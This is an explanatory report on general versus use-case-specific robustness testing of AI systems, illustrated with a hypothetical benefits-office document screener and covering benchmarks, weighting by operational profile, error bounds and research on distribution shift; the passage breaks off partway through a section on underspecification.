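# Testing the Robustness of AI Systems by Simulation: Use-Case-Specific and General Tests

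## What general and use-case-specific robustness simulations are

Robustness testing means changing the conditions in which an AI system works and measuring how much its performance drops. Developers use it to find faults before release, and organisations that buy or run a system use it to judge whether the system is ready for their work. Much of this testing is done in simulation because waiting for bad photographs, confused users or hostile inputs to appear in real use is slow and can harm people.

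A perturbation is a change that testers make to a system's inputs or surroundings, such as blur, a missing page or a misleading answer. A general robustness test applies one fixed set of perturbations and measures to many systems, whatever their use. A use-case-specific simulation bases its conditions, how often they occur and how it measures error on one intended use. A buyer can use a general test to compare twenty products on equal terms, but a specific simulation gives more direct evidence of whether one of them will do the buyer's job.

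A benefits office might ask claimants to upload payslips, bank statements and a tenancy agreement, then use software to identify each document and check that every page is there. If something is missing, the software flags the claim as incomplete, which stops it until the claimant sends more. ServiceNow's *Screen an uploaded document type using the Document Screening AI skill* (2026) describes a similar product that classifies uploads in social-benefits cases, compares them with what the case requires and drafts messages asking for replacements.

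The office's software is an automated decision system, which means it makes or materially supports decisions about people. An impact assessment is a structured record of such a system's purpose, risks, tests and safeguards. An organisation usually writes it before using the system.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Robustness is the extent to which a system maintains a stated level of performance when stated conditions change. Calling the office's system "robust" is therefore incomplete without specifying the performance measure and the changed conditions. The measure might be the share of documents the system identifies correctly, or the share of complete claims it lets through. The system might maintain its performance on blurred photographs but not on bank statements in a new layout.

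Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, break a robustness claim into four components. The target is whatever must stay stable, most often the system's performance in use. The modifier is whatever changes, the domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the amount by which the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, when

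d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures the distance between two values of the target and do(M = m) means that somebody sets the modifier to m. In the office, T could be the percentage of complete claims that pass without a flag, M the sharpness of the photographs, and D everything from a sharp image to a slightly blurred one. Suppose the percentage drops at worst from 97 to 95. The system is then robust at a tolerance of three points and fails at a tolerance of one.

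*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) breaks robustness down into two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what? The paper responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no metrics or thresholds for robustness. It compares two similar neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, which finds kidney cancer in tissue slides, against six kinds of deliberate attack. To test the other, which finds signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, they trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and ran it on American ones. This tests robustness to distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built on and those it is used on. Withstanding deliberate attacks would be poor evidence that a system can handle such a shift.

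A stable output is also of little use unless it is correct. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the example of a classifier that answers "dogs" to every input, which is perfectly robust but useless. They therefore measure agreement with the true label. The problem is more serious for the office because some changes to the input also change the correct answer. Blurring a bank statement does not, but removing a page changes the correct answer from "complete" to "incomplete", so a system that still answers "complete" has failed.

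A tester also cannot ask for the same safety margin around every input, as Hornischer (2026) shows with a short proof in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. The proof assumes that a series of tiny changes can turn any realistic image into any other, with a realistic image at every step. Suppose the office's system flags one image and accepts another, and that whenever it flags an image, it also flags every image within some fixed distance. The flagged image can be changed into the accepted one in steps shorter than that distance. The system must flag the image after the first step, so it must also flag the image after the second, and so on up to the last, which it accepts. This is a contradiction, so only a system that flags every realistic image or none can meet the demand. Hornischer considers letting the margin vary with the input, which he finds too weak, or making it probabilistic,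 which he finds more promising. In practice, anyone who claims that a system is robust has to state where the claim applies.

### Five forms of simulation

In the simplest simulation, testers alter existing records. For example, they blur a photograph, delete a page or misspell a name in a stored claim. They then run the system on the original and the altered copy and compare the results. General tests consist mostly of altered records like these.

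Replay means running a system on recorded past cases to see what it would have decided. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with Colorado's labour department in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. They tested a language model that suggests follow-up questions on unemployment claims, using real historical claims and the agency's own adjudicators, in a secure computing environment that the agency controlled. Replay is weak at testing what happens after the system's first move, because a past claimant cannot answer a question that nobody asked at the time.

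Following the case further requires a closed-loop simulation, in which the system's outputs affect its next inputs. In a simulator for a self-driving car, turning the wheel changes the next camera image. In a virtual benefits office, a flag from the system would trigger a letter, which would prompt a second upload for the system to check.

A simulated user is a program, usually a language model, that plays the person dealing with the system, for instance a claimant who misreads the letter and uploads the same page again. A simulated population consists of thousands of artificial people or households with the mix of incomes, documents and phones that the tester expects in reality. The tester can then see which groups get flagged and how many people give up.

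All of these depend on simulation validity, which is how well results in a simulation match results in the real setting it represents. For example, a language model playing a confused claimant may act confused in ways that real claimants don't.

### A scale with four parts

Robustness simulations can be more or less specific to a use case in four respects: which inputs occur and how often, how much of the system is tested, which errors count, and whether one decision affects later ones. A test can use inputs that are highly specific to one use case and still be fairly general in the other three respects.

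Frequency is the easiest part to overlook. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define an image classifier's corruption robustness as its average accuracy over a set of corruptions, with each corruption's probability approximating its frequency in the real world. Their benchmark nonetheless gives its 15 types of corruption equal weight, a reasonable default for a test with no particular user in mind. A specific simulation puts the frequencies back. Software engineers call the inputs of one application, with their probabilities, its operational profile. Zhao and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells and compute the chance of an error on the next input as

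λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the error rate inside that cell. A cell that never comes up adds nothing to the sum, however badly the system does there. The same group warn, in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), that testers who ignore the profile may spend their budget on failures that users will hardly ever meet. For the benefits office the profile would include the share of phone photographs among the uploads, and weighting by it can change which of two products looks better.

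A test's scope matters because people deal with whole systems. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from the country's AI safety institute, describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product, including its filters, data sources and tools. A model that invents a historical fact when tested alone may invent a refund policy once a company builds it into a customer-service chatbot. In the benefits office, the system includes the list of documents that each benefit requires and the caseworker who can overrule a flag. The caseworker may catch a misread page before it does harm, but an out-of-date list may lead to a wrong flag even if the software reads the page perfectly. The system can even include the claimant. DWP's *AI in upload journeys*, which presents early thinking from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions,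 sketches a design in which users review and correct the software's interpretation of their documents.

Some errors do more harm than others. Singapore AISI suggests that the evaluator of a hiring tool might care most about recall, the share of deserving candidates it finds, while precision, the share of its removals that are justified, may matter more for a content moderation tool. In the benefits office, wrongly flagging a complete claim can delay someone's rent money, while missing a gap in a claim takes up staff time later. An average can hide such errors altogether. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, reports that swapping easily confused words in test questions changed around fifty of each model's answers. In a benefits office, those would be decisions about fifty different households. Yet every model's accuracy stayed almost the same, because about as many answers became right by accident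 as became wrong.

Finally, a test may assess each decision on its own or also follow its consequences. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that predicts loan applicants' default risk. It starts out fair, but after some months marginalised groups pay higher interest because more privileged applicants have learned to game the model. The office's feedback loop is shorter. ServiceNow's *Document Screening AI Skill for Public Sector Digital Services* describes software that automatically checks a corrected document when the claimant uploads it again, so a layout that the software misreads once could stop the same claim twice.

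Some tests are designed to fall between the general and specific ends. One example is ARIA, a programme set up by the US standards institute NIST, which Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*. Real people use whole applications in invented scenarios, so ARIA is near the specific end in where it draws the boundary of the system. Its scenarios, however, are proxies, which resemble real uses without copying any one of them. For example, to find out whether an application can protect private data, testers see whether it reveals the plot of a television programme. NIST can repeat this task and give it to every application, but the results are less closely tied to any particular context of use, the stated role and conditions for which a tester offers a result as evidence. Whether success at protecting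 a plot predicts success at protecting a medical record is a question of simulation validity, which Schwartz and colleagues planned to examine in each round.

### What a general suite contains

A typical general suite combines image corruptions, text noise and standard attacks. ImageNet-C, the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 corruptions, including blur, fog, sensor noise and heavy compression, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. For each corruption, the tester adds up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divides the sum by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The final score is the average of the 15 results.

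For text, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases well-known sets of test questions and adds typos, stray spaces, quotation marks and emotional phrases to them. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single perturbation changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. The method assumes that the changes don't alter the right answer. The team checked this with a language model as judge and with human annotators on the riskiest edits, and found that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

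Attacks search for the worst case among small changes to an input, while corruption tests measure average performance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) runs a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack against image classifiers and publishes the results on a leaderboard, which covered more than 120 models.

The main arguments for such suites are speed, repeatability and comparison. Tran's library holds 68 text perturbations, and the ones that need no language model take a median of 23.8 microseconds each. Given the same text, settings and random seed, they return identical output, so two laboratories can be sure they ran the same test. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a shared benchmark partly to stop researchers from picking the corruptions that made their own methods look good. Croce and colleagues had a similar reason, since developers who test their own defences tend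 to overestimate them.

### The benefits office, tested both ways

A ready-made general test exists for software that reads documents. In *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed or displayed 1,355 pages and captured each in five conditions: scanned, warped, photographed from a screen, badly lit and tilted. They scored how accurately about 20 systems recovered the text, tables and formulas. One conventional tool, Marker, scored 70 out of 100 on scans but 41 on tilted photographs, which should rule it out for an office whose claimants photograph their documents with their phones. The best system, a small model built for documents, scored above 92 in all five conditions.

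But the pages come from sources such as academic papers, books, magazines and financial reports. A bigger problem for the office is that Cui and colleagues retook any photograph that was illegible or had lost significant content at the edges. This was reasonable because they wanted to measure reading rather than careless photography, but the office's system is there in large part to catch careless photography.

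A specific test would start from the office's own past claims and keep the unreadable photographs, missing pages and wrong documents in their usual proportions. It would also keep letters in old layouts. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (2022) supports this, as it found that classifiers that did well on a standard collection did worse on newly gathered documents of the same 16 types. The classifiers also had trouble telling these new documents from ones that belonged to none of the types.

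| Part of the scale | General test of the office's system | Specific test of the office's system |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Standard pages, five capture conditions in equal numbers | The office's own uploads, in their usual proportions |
| Boundary | The model that reads the page | Reader, list of required documents, letters and caseworker |
| Errors | Mistakes in text, tables and formulas | Complete claims stopped, incomplete claims missed |
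| Time | Each page on its own | Each flag followed through to the next upload |

The specific test takes more work because someone has to establish the right answer for every claim and protect the claimants' data, and the test in the last row of the table needs simulated claimants or real volunteers. Its result would also be hard to compare with another agency's, a difficulty that Singapore AISI lists among the open problems of system testing.

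Both tests need a standard for judging results, and an agency may not have one. Social Security Scotland, for example, uses a digital reader to take information from benefits application forms. According to its *Reports and assessments relating to AI Document Understanding* (2025), the agency had no formal targets or benchmarks for judging the tool's success.

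## Why a general robustness score may not hold for a particular use

A general robustness score is an average over conditions the test's designers chose. An organisation that uses the system will meet those conditions in different proportions, and some mistakes will harm it more than others. Either can change which of two systems is better for it, even if the general test measured both correctly.

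### How frequencies can reverse a ranking

Suppose the benefits office is choosing between products A and B. Both have trouble with uploads that are blurred, dark, incomplete or in an old layout. The table gives invented error rates for each product, the equal weights of a general test, and the mix of difficult uploads the office receives.

| Condition | Errors by A | Errors by B | Weight in the general test | Share at the office |
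|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 4% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Dark | 6% | 16% | 25% | 10% |
| Incomplete | 20% | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| Old layout | 18% | 14% | 25% | 30% |

With four broad conditions in place of many small cells, the operational-profile formula gives a system's expected error as

R(w) = Σ wᵢ eᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of uploads in condition i and eᵢ is the error rate there.

With equal weights, A errs on 12% of difficult uploads and B on 13%, so A does better on the general test. With the office's own frequencies as weights, A's error rate is 0.4 + 0.6 + 10 + 5.4 = 16.4% and B's is 1.4 + 1.6 + 4 + 4.2 = 11.2%. A would therefore make 52 more mistakes than B per 1,000 difficult uploads at this office.

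Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, point out that an equally weighted score matches the expected error only when every part of the input space is equally likely to come up. How much this matters varies. When Zhao and colleagues estimated the error of a classifier of handwritten digits under small perturbations, they got 10.7% with equal weights and 3.7% with weights from an estimated profile of how often different inputs occur. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the two figures were 23.8% and 23.4%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the digits' much more uneven profile. In a toy problem, weighting by the profile raised the error from 0.30% to 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the two classes, where most of the mistakes happened. These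 comparisons varied only the weights on the inputs. The profiles were also estimated from the datasets themselves, so the figures don't measure the gap for any real user.

How designers divide up the conditions also changes the weights. If the general test split blurred uploads into camera shake and poor focus, with the same error rates for both, A's lead would grow from 1 point to 2.8. If it split incomplete uploads into missing pages and cut-off edges instead, B would win by 13.6% to 12%. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a way to detect this problem. Two corruptions overlap when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other, and a benchmark with many overlapping corruptions gives too much weight to one ability.

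ImageNet-C also weights the corruptions when it divides each network's errors by AlexNet's. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier paper on the benchmark, explains that some corruptions are harder than others and that the division makes them comparable. But an improvement of one point then counts for more on a corruption that AlexNet handled well, whether or not users often encounter it. The same paper defines a relative score, which measures the drop in performance by first subtracting each network's error on clean images. The drop alone could mislead the office. A product that errs on 15% of clear documents and 17% of blurred ones loses only two points, but it makes over four times as many mistakes on blurred documents as A.

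### How far the two averages can differ

The office can work out a limit on how far the general score may be from its own expected error. Compared with the general test, the office's mix has 15 points less weight on blurred uploads, 15 less on dark ones, 25 more on incomplete ones and 5 more on old layouts. The increases and decreases cancel because both sets of weights add up to 100%. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the total variation distance between the office's frequencies p and the test's weights g:

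TV(p, g) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ| = ½ (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30.

Going from the test's weights to the office's therefore means moving 30% of the total weight between conditions. Each bit of weight that moves changes the average by its size times the difference between two error rates, and that difference can't be larger than the gap between the system's highest and lowest rates. It follows that

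|R(p) − R(g)| ≤ TV(p, g) × (highest eᵢ − lowest eᵢ).

For A, the change can be at most 0.30 × 16 = 4.8 points, and it is 4.4. For B, it can be at most 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 points, and it is 1.8. A system with similar error rates in all conditions will have a similar average error rate in any mix of them.

The office can apply the same reasoning to a ranking by using the differences between the two products' error rates. A's error rate minus B's is −10, −10, +12 and +4 points in the four conditions, a spread of 22. The gap between the products can therefore move by up to 0.30 × 22 = 6.6 points, far more than A's lead of 1 point. Moving 5% of the weight from blurred to incomplete uploads would put B ahead.

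This also shows how accurately the office needs to know its frequencies. B leads by 5.2 points, so it stays ahead under any change in the mix with a total variation distance below 5.2 / 22, or about 0.24. A random sample of 400 difficult uploads would estimate the share of incomplete ones to within about five points, which is easily accurate enough here. Zhao and colleagues note that the data for estimating a profile don't need correct answers attached, which makes them easier to collect, though staff would still have to check for missing pages to count incomplete uploads. They also suggest using simulations, expert judgement and records from earlier applications, and updating the profile while the system is in use.

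The bound covers only differences in frequency. It assumes that a system's error rate on the general test's blurred documents is the same as on the office's. If the office's rates are eᵢ′ instead, the full difference between the office's expected error and the general score is

Σ (pᵢ − gᵢ) eᵢ + Σ pᵢ (eᵢ′ − eᵢ).

The first sum comes from the difference in mix, and the second from differences between the documents within each condition. The total variation between the two mixes does not limit the second sum. For instance, if a suite's makers retook every illegible photograph, the error rate for "blurred" may be much lower on the suite than in the office.

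Some uploads may also fit none of the tested conditions. As one remedy, Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most common kinds of input until they cover, say, 99% of the profile, then assuming the worst about the rest. Suppose 4% of the office's difficult uploads are of untested kinds. Even if B failed on all of them and A on none, B's error would be 14.8% and A's 15.7%, so the office could still choose B.

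### When some errors cost more than others

So far every mistake has counted the same. To allow for the different amounts of harm that errors do, a tester gives each type of error k a cost cₖ and calculates

C(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₖ cₖ eᵢₖ,

where eᵢₖ is the rate of error k in condition i.

Suppose that in the benefits office, every mistake on a blurred, dark or old-layout document stops a complete claim, and every mistake on an incomplete upload misses a gap. In 100 difficult uploads, A would then wrongly stop 6.4 claims and miss 10 gaps, while B would wrongly stop 7.2 claims and miss 4 gaps. If stopping a complete claim does five times as much harm as missing a gap, A's total harm is 5 × 6.4 + 10 = 42 and B's is 5 × 7.2 + 4 = 40, so B is still slightly better. If it does ten times as much harm, the totals are 74 for A and 76 for B, so A is better. The two products do equal harm at a ratio of 7.5.

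The office therefore can't choose between A and B on error rates and frequencies alone. Someone also has to decide how much a late rent payment matters compared with an hour of a caseworker's time, and claimants may disagree with managers about this. If a single ratio is too hard to defend, the office can report the break-even point and ask whether the true ratio is probably above or below it.

### Robustness as a relation

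Freiesleben and Grote define robustness relative to a domain and a tolerance, so A can be more robust than B for one choice of domain and tolerance and less robust for another. A supplier could truthfully advertise either result. Suppose both products err on 2% of clear, complete documents in current layouts. If the domain is blurred and dark uploads and the tolerance is five percentage points, A is robust because its error rate rises by at most four points, while B is not because its error rate rises by 14. If the domain is all four conditions and the tolerance is 15 points, B is robust and A is not, because A's error rate rises by 18 points on incomplete uploads.

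Under this definition, every condition in the domain counts equally, however rare it is, because one excessive drop makes the claim false. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights possible situations by how likely they are and so can give a reassuring estimate when a disaster is improbable. The office's weighted average has the same weakness. If a product failed on every upload from the few claimants who use a particular screen reader, the average would barely move. The office can use an average to predict how many mistakes it will have to correct, but it also needs a separate limit on the error rate in any condition where failure would do serious harm. Average and worst-case results can differ considerably. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the two across types of perturbation in leading image classifiers.

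Testers can also use the bound to make a claim about robustness to changes in the mix of cases. For any mix of the four conditions within a total variation distance of 0.30 of the office's present mix, B's error stays within 2.4 points of 11.2%, while A's could move by up to 4.8 points from 16.4%. This is a further advantage of B if the office expects banks to redesign their statements next year.

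No domain can include all possible data, because every model performs worse on some data. Tamponi and colleagues say the choice of domain should depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. For example, a system that reads hospital scans may have to work with other scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Blurring and tilting would be obvious changes to test in photographs, while typing errors and changed words would be more relevant for text.

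### When robustness to one change costs robustness to another

The office would ideally buy a product that does well in every condition, but for some tasks this is impossible. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses a simple guessing task to prove that robustness to one kind of perturbation can rule out robustness to another.

Suppose a system has to guess a hidden label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. It sees one strong clue, a number that matches the label with some fixed probability, and many weak clues, noisy numbers that each lean only slightly towards the label but together carry a lot of information. One attacker may change every number by a tiny amount, which is enough to make all the weak clues look as they would under the opposite label but too little to reverse the strong clue. A second attacker may change the numbers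 by a fixed total amount, and uses all of it to reverse the strong clue.

Now consider an input whose strong clue points to +1 and whose weak clues point to −1. It could be a +1 case after the first attack or a −1 case after the second, and nothing in the input tells these apart. Let a be the probability that the system answers +1 to such an input, and b the probability that it answers +1 to the mirror image, with a strong clue for −1 and weak clues for +1. Then

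accuracy under the first attack = ½ (a + 1 − b),

accuracy under the second attack = ½ (b + 1 − a).

The two accuracies always add up to 1, so any gain against one attack is an equal loss against the other. Their average is 50%, the same as for a system that always answers +1. Attackers who choose their changes more cleverly can only lower accuracy.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove a slightly weaker result for two kinds of change: tiny changes to every pixel, and small rotations and shifts of the whole image. In one numerical version of their task, one classifier errs less than 10% of the time under the pixel changes, and another errs less than 10% of the time under rotations and shifts. But every classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two kinds of change.

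The paper's experiments, which varied only the inputs, found a similar but smaller trade-off in trained networks. On handwritten digits, a network trained against pixel changes alone was right 91.4% of the time under that attack, and one trained against rotations and shifts was right 94.6% of the time under rotations and shifts. The best network trained against both was right 89.6% of the time under pixel changes and 85.6% under rotations and shifts. On small colour photographs, a network trained only against rotations and shifts got every image wrong under the pixel attack.

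Mixtures of perturbations can be harder still. The digit network trained against both attacks was right 83.8% of the time when the attacker could pick the worse one for each image, but only 62.6% when the attacker could blend them. The office's uploads can also combine problems, as in a dark photograph that shows an old layout. If such uploads are common, they need their own row in the table used for the office's formula.

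These results concern deliberate attacks, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that their guessing task is much simpler than real data. For ordinary corruptions such as blur, they note only that earlier studies found no classifier that handled every type best. So the proof makes it plausible that part of what makes A good with blurred documents also makes it worse with incomplete ones, but A's developers may instead have trained it on too few incomplete claims.

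A system can sometimes also avoid the trade-off by sorting its inputs. In the photograph experiments, rotated images had black areas at the edges, so a system could detect them and send them to the network trained for rotations. Tramèr and Boneh observe that this would achieve the best possible average over the two attacks. If the office could reliably detect blurred and dark uploads, it could send those to A and the rest to B, which would reduce its expected error to 9.2%. Sorting is impossible in the guessing task because the two attacks produce identical inputs.

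### What a clean run of simulations proves

Building its own simulation would let the office use the right mix of conditions and the right costs. Suppose it simulates 300 claims in its usual proportions and the system makes no mistakes. If the system's true failure rate on simulated claims is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

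(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.01.

The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails on no more than about 1% of simulated claims. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit after n clean runs is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

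The rule assumes that the runs are independent draws from the office's mix. Three hundred versions of one claim with different amounts of blur would provide little evidence about other claims. The upper limit on the failure rate is also much higher for any one part of the mix. If a tenth of the 300 uploads are blurred, the office has only 30 failure-free runs for blurred uploads, and their failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. The same is true of a small group of claimants, so an office that needs assurance about one group has to simulate extra cases for it.

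More runs reduce this uncertainty, but they do nothing about a mismatch between the simulation and reality. Total variation distance gives a way to express the problem, this time between all real inputs and all simulated ones. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and a failure of the system is one such event. As long as the system responds to a given input in the same way in both settings,

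real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + TV(real, simulated).

Suppose 5% of the office's uploads are photographs of a phone screen showing a banking app, the simulation includes none, and the system fails on all of them. A million simulated runs without a failure would bring the first term close to zero, but the system would fail on one in twenty real uploads. Assessors can't determine the second term from the simulation's results alone, so they have to check the simulation against real cases.

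A specific simulation can be worse than a general suite if its designers left out something important. General suites include many conditions that a particular office might not think of. For example, the office's test in the table above would not show how the system handles pages that claimants photographed upside down.

### Finding rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a simulation with a realistic mix of inputs will usually miss them. Suppose one upload in 1,000 shows a torn page, and the system fails on 30% of torn pages and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate is 0.03%, so a simulation of 1,000 uploads would have about a 74% chance of showing no failures.

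Importance sampling deals with this by simulating the dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If p(x) is the real probability of an input x and s(x) is the probability with which the tester simulates it, each failure counts as p(x)/s(x) failures:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ F(xⱼ) p(xⱼ)/s(xⱼ),

where F(xⱼ) is 1 if run j fails and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the right answer, because each input comes up s(x)/p(x) times as often as it should and counts for p(x)/s(x) as much.

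If the office uses torn pages in half of its 1,000 runs, it can expect about 150 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 150 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.03%, which is the correct rate. Ordinary sampling would take about 590,000 runs to give an equally precise estimate.

The method depends on knowing how common the dangerous cases are. If torn pages make up three uploads in 1,000 and the office assumes one in 1,000, its estimate will be a third of what it should be, however many runs it does. The office must also allow some chance of simulating every kind of input that might cause a failure. If the system also fails on handwritten notes and the office has set their probability to zero, the simulation will never reveal those failures.

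Testers who don't know where the failures are can use multi-level splitting, which approaches rare failures in stages. The tester scores each run by how close it came to failing, keeps the closest tenth and generates new runs from those. Repeating this six times reaches failures with a probability of about one in a million, since 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. With 1,000 runs per stage, this takes about 6,000 runs, whereas ordinary sampling would need millions. Dong and colleagues used a version of this method to estimate how often image classifiers fail within small regions of the input space.

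### When a general test is enough

The office doesn't need to know how often each condition occurs in its own uploads if one product is better in every condition. Suppose a third product, C, errs on 3% of blurred uploads, 5% of dark ones, 7% of incomplete ones and 12% of those in an old layout. C has a lower error rate than A and B in each condition, so it has the lowest expected error rate in any mix of the four. If some types of error are more serious than others, C must also do at least as well as A and B on each type in each condition.

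A general test can also show whether a product meets a fixed standard, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest error rates. In any mix, both A and B pass if the office can accept mistakes on 20% of difficult uploads, and both fail if it can accept only 3%. When one product has a large overall lead, the office can use a rough guess at its own frequencies to compare that lead with the total variation distance times the spread of the differences.

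The results for each condition may be useful even where the overall ranking is unreliable. An office that has the four error rates for A and B can apply its own weights to them without running either product again. It cannot do this if the suppliers publish only an average.

The weights matter less to a developer who is looking for faults. Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. A developer can use a general suite to find that a product performs poorly on tilted pages before anyone knows how many customers tilt their phones.

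All these shortcuts work for a buyer only if error rates in a general suite are close to those on the buyer's own documents under the same conditions, and only experiments can establish whether they are.

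## Experiments on whether general robustness carries over to specific conditions

Researchers check whether results from a general suite hold under more specific conditions by giving the same models both a general test and a more specific one, then comparing the scores. The experiments in this section all use recorded inputs, mostly images, and vary only those inputs unless stated otherwise. The best-known experiments date from 2020 and 2021. Newer models have long outperformed the models tested then, so the patterns in the error rates matter more today than the rates themselves.

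### Synthetic corruptions and natural changes

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. All the classifiers sorted pictures into the categories of ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind ImageNet-C. For the synthetic conditions, the researchers altered existing photographs with changes of artistic style, deliberate attacks and 38 kinds of corruption. The natural conditions used unaltered pictures from other sources. One set, ImageNetV2, came from repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, while others showed familiar objects in varied scenes or consisted of video frames.

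Accurate classifiers tend to do well on every test, so a simple comparison of scores would mostly have picked up general ability. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, to classifiers trained without any special robustness method. It predicts accuracy on changed data from accuracy on standard data. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

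where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard data and acc₂ its accuracy on the changed data.

Robustness to synthetic changes hardly carried over to the natural test sets. Among classifiers with robustness training or extra training data, robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained. For robustness to deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, predicted effective robustness better than others, but none predicted it consistently across the natural sets.

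This result could mislead a buyer, because effective robustness leaves out the part of a model's performance that comes from ordinary accuracy. Like the relative score for ImageNet-C, it can give a better score to a model that makes more mistakes on the changed data. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy predicted the results of the standard classifiers almost perfectly, so a buyer who already knew it would have learned little more from the corruption score.

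ImageNetV2 is also an odd test of the benefits of corruption training, since its photographs were not designed to be blurrier or noisier than the originals. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) studied natural changes that were closer to the synthetic ones. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also gathered 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Finally, they took pictures of storefronts from Google Street View, which let them vary the camera, year or country while keeping the other two the same.

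The table gives some of their error rates for one standard network. AugMix and DeepAugment, which distort the training images, both improve results on ImageNet-C.

| Test images | Standard training | With AugMix | With DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 200 categories | 7.9% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Artistic renditions of the same categories | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| North American storefronts, same camera | 27.2% | 26.6% | 30.5% |
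| North American storefronts, older camera | 28.6% | 28.0% | 31.2% |
| French storefronts | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% |

Both methods reduced the error rate on the renditions by five or six percentage points. Neither helped much with the French storefronts, where the error rate was about twice as high as in North America, and DeepAugment raised it slightly. French shops differ in their architecture and design, and distorting pictures of North American shops does not reproduce those differences. Another experiment used photographs of clothes and varied the zoom, the viewpoint and how much of each garment was hidden. No method did much to reduce the performance gap there either.

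The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues tested a combination of DeepAugment and AugMix on the same artistic renditions and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Synthetic robustness seems to carry over when the real change affects an image's texture or sharpness, but not when it affects what the image shows. If so, the benefits office could learn something about blurred payslips from a general blur test, but little about a bank's new statement layout. Even the evidence on blur is limited, because Hendrycks and colleagues found that the same methods helped on synthetic and real blur, which doesn't show that error rates are the same on both.

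### Models that match on ordinary data and differ elsewhere

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train a model on the rest and test it on the part they held out. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models that do equally well on held-out data can behave differently elsewhere. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many such models. Which one the developer gets may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines details such as the model's starting values.

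The experiments follow the same steps in each field:

1. The researchers repeat a training procedure several times and change only a small part of it, usually the seed.
2. They confirm that the resulting models score almost the same on held-out data.
3. They give every model a stress test designed for the application, such as images from a new type of camera.
4. They check whether the models' scores now vary more, whether the held-out scores predict the new ones, and whether the differences are too systematic to be chance.

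In the image recognition experiment, 50 separately trained copies of one network averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. Two copies with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs could therefore get quite different scores on a general robustness suite.

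One of the medical cases concerns acute kidney injury, a common complication in hospital patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on the health records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using five seeds for each of three network types. The models predict every six hours whether a patient will develop the injury within 48 hours.

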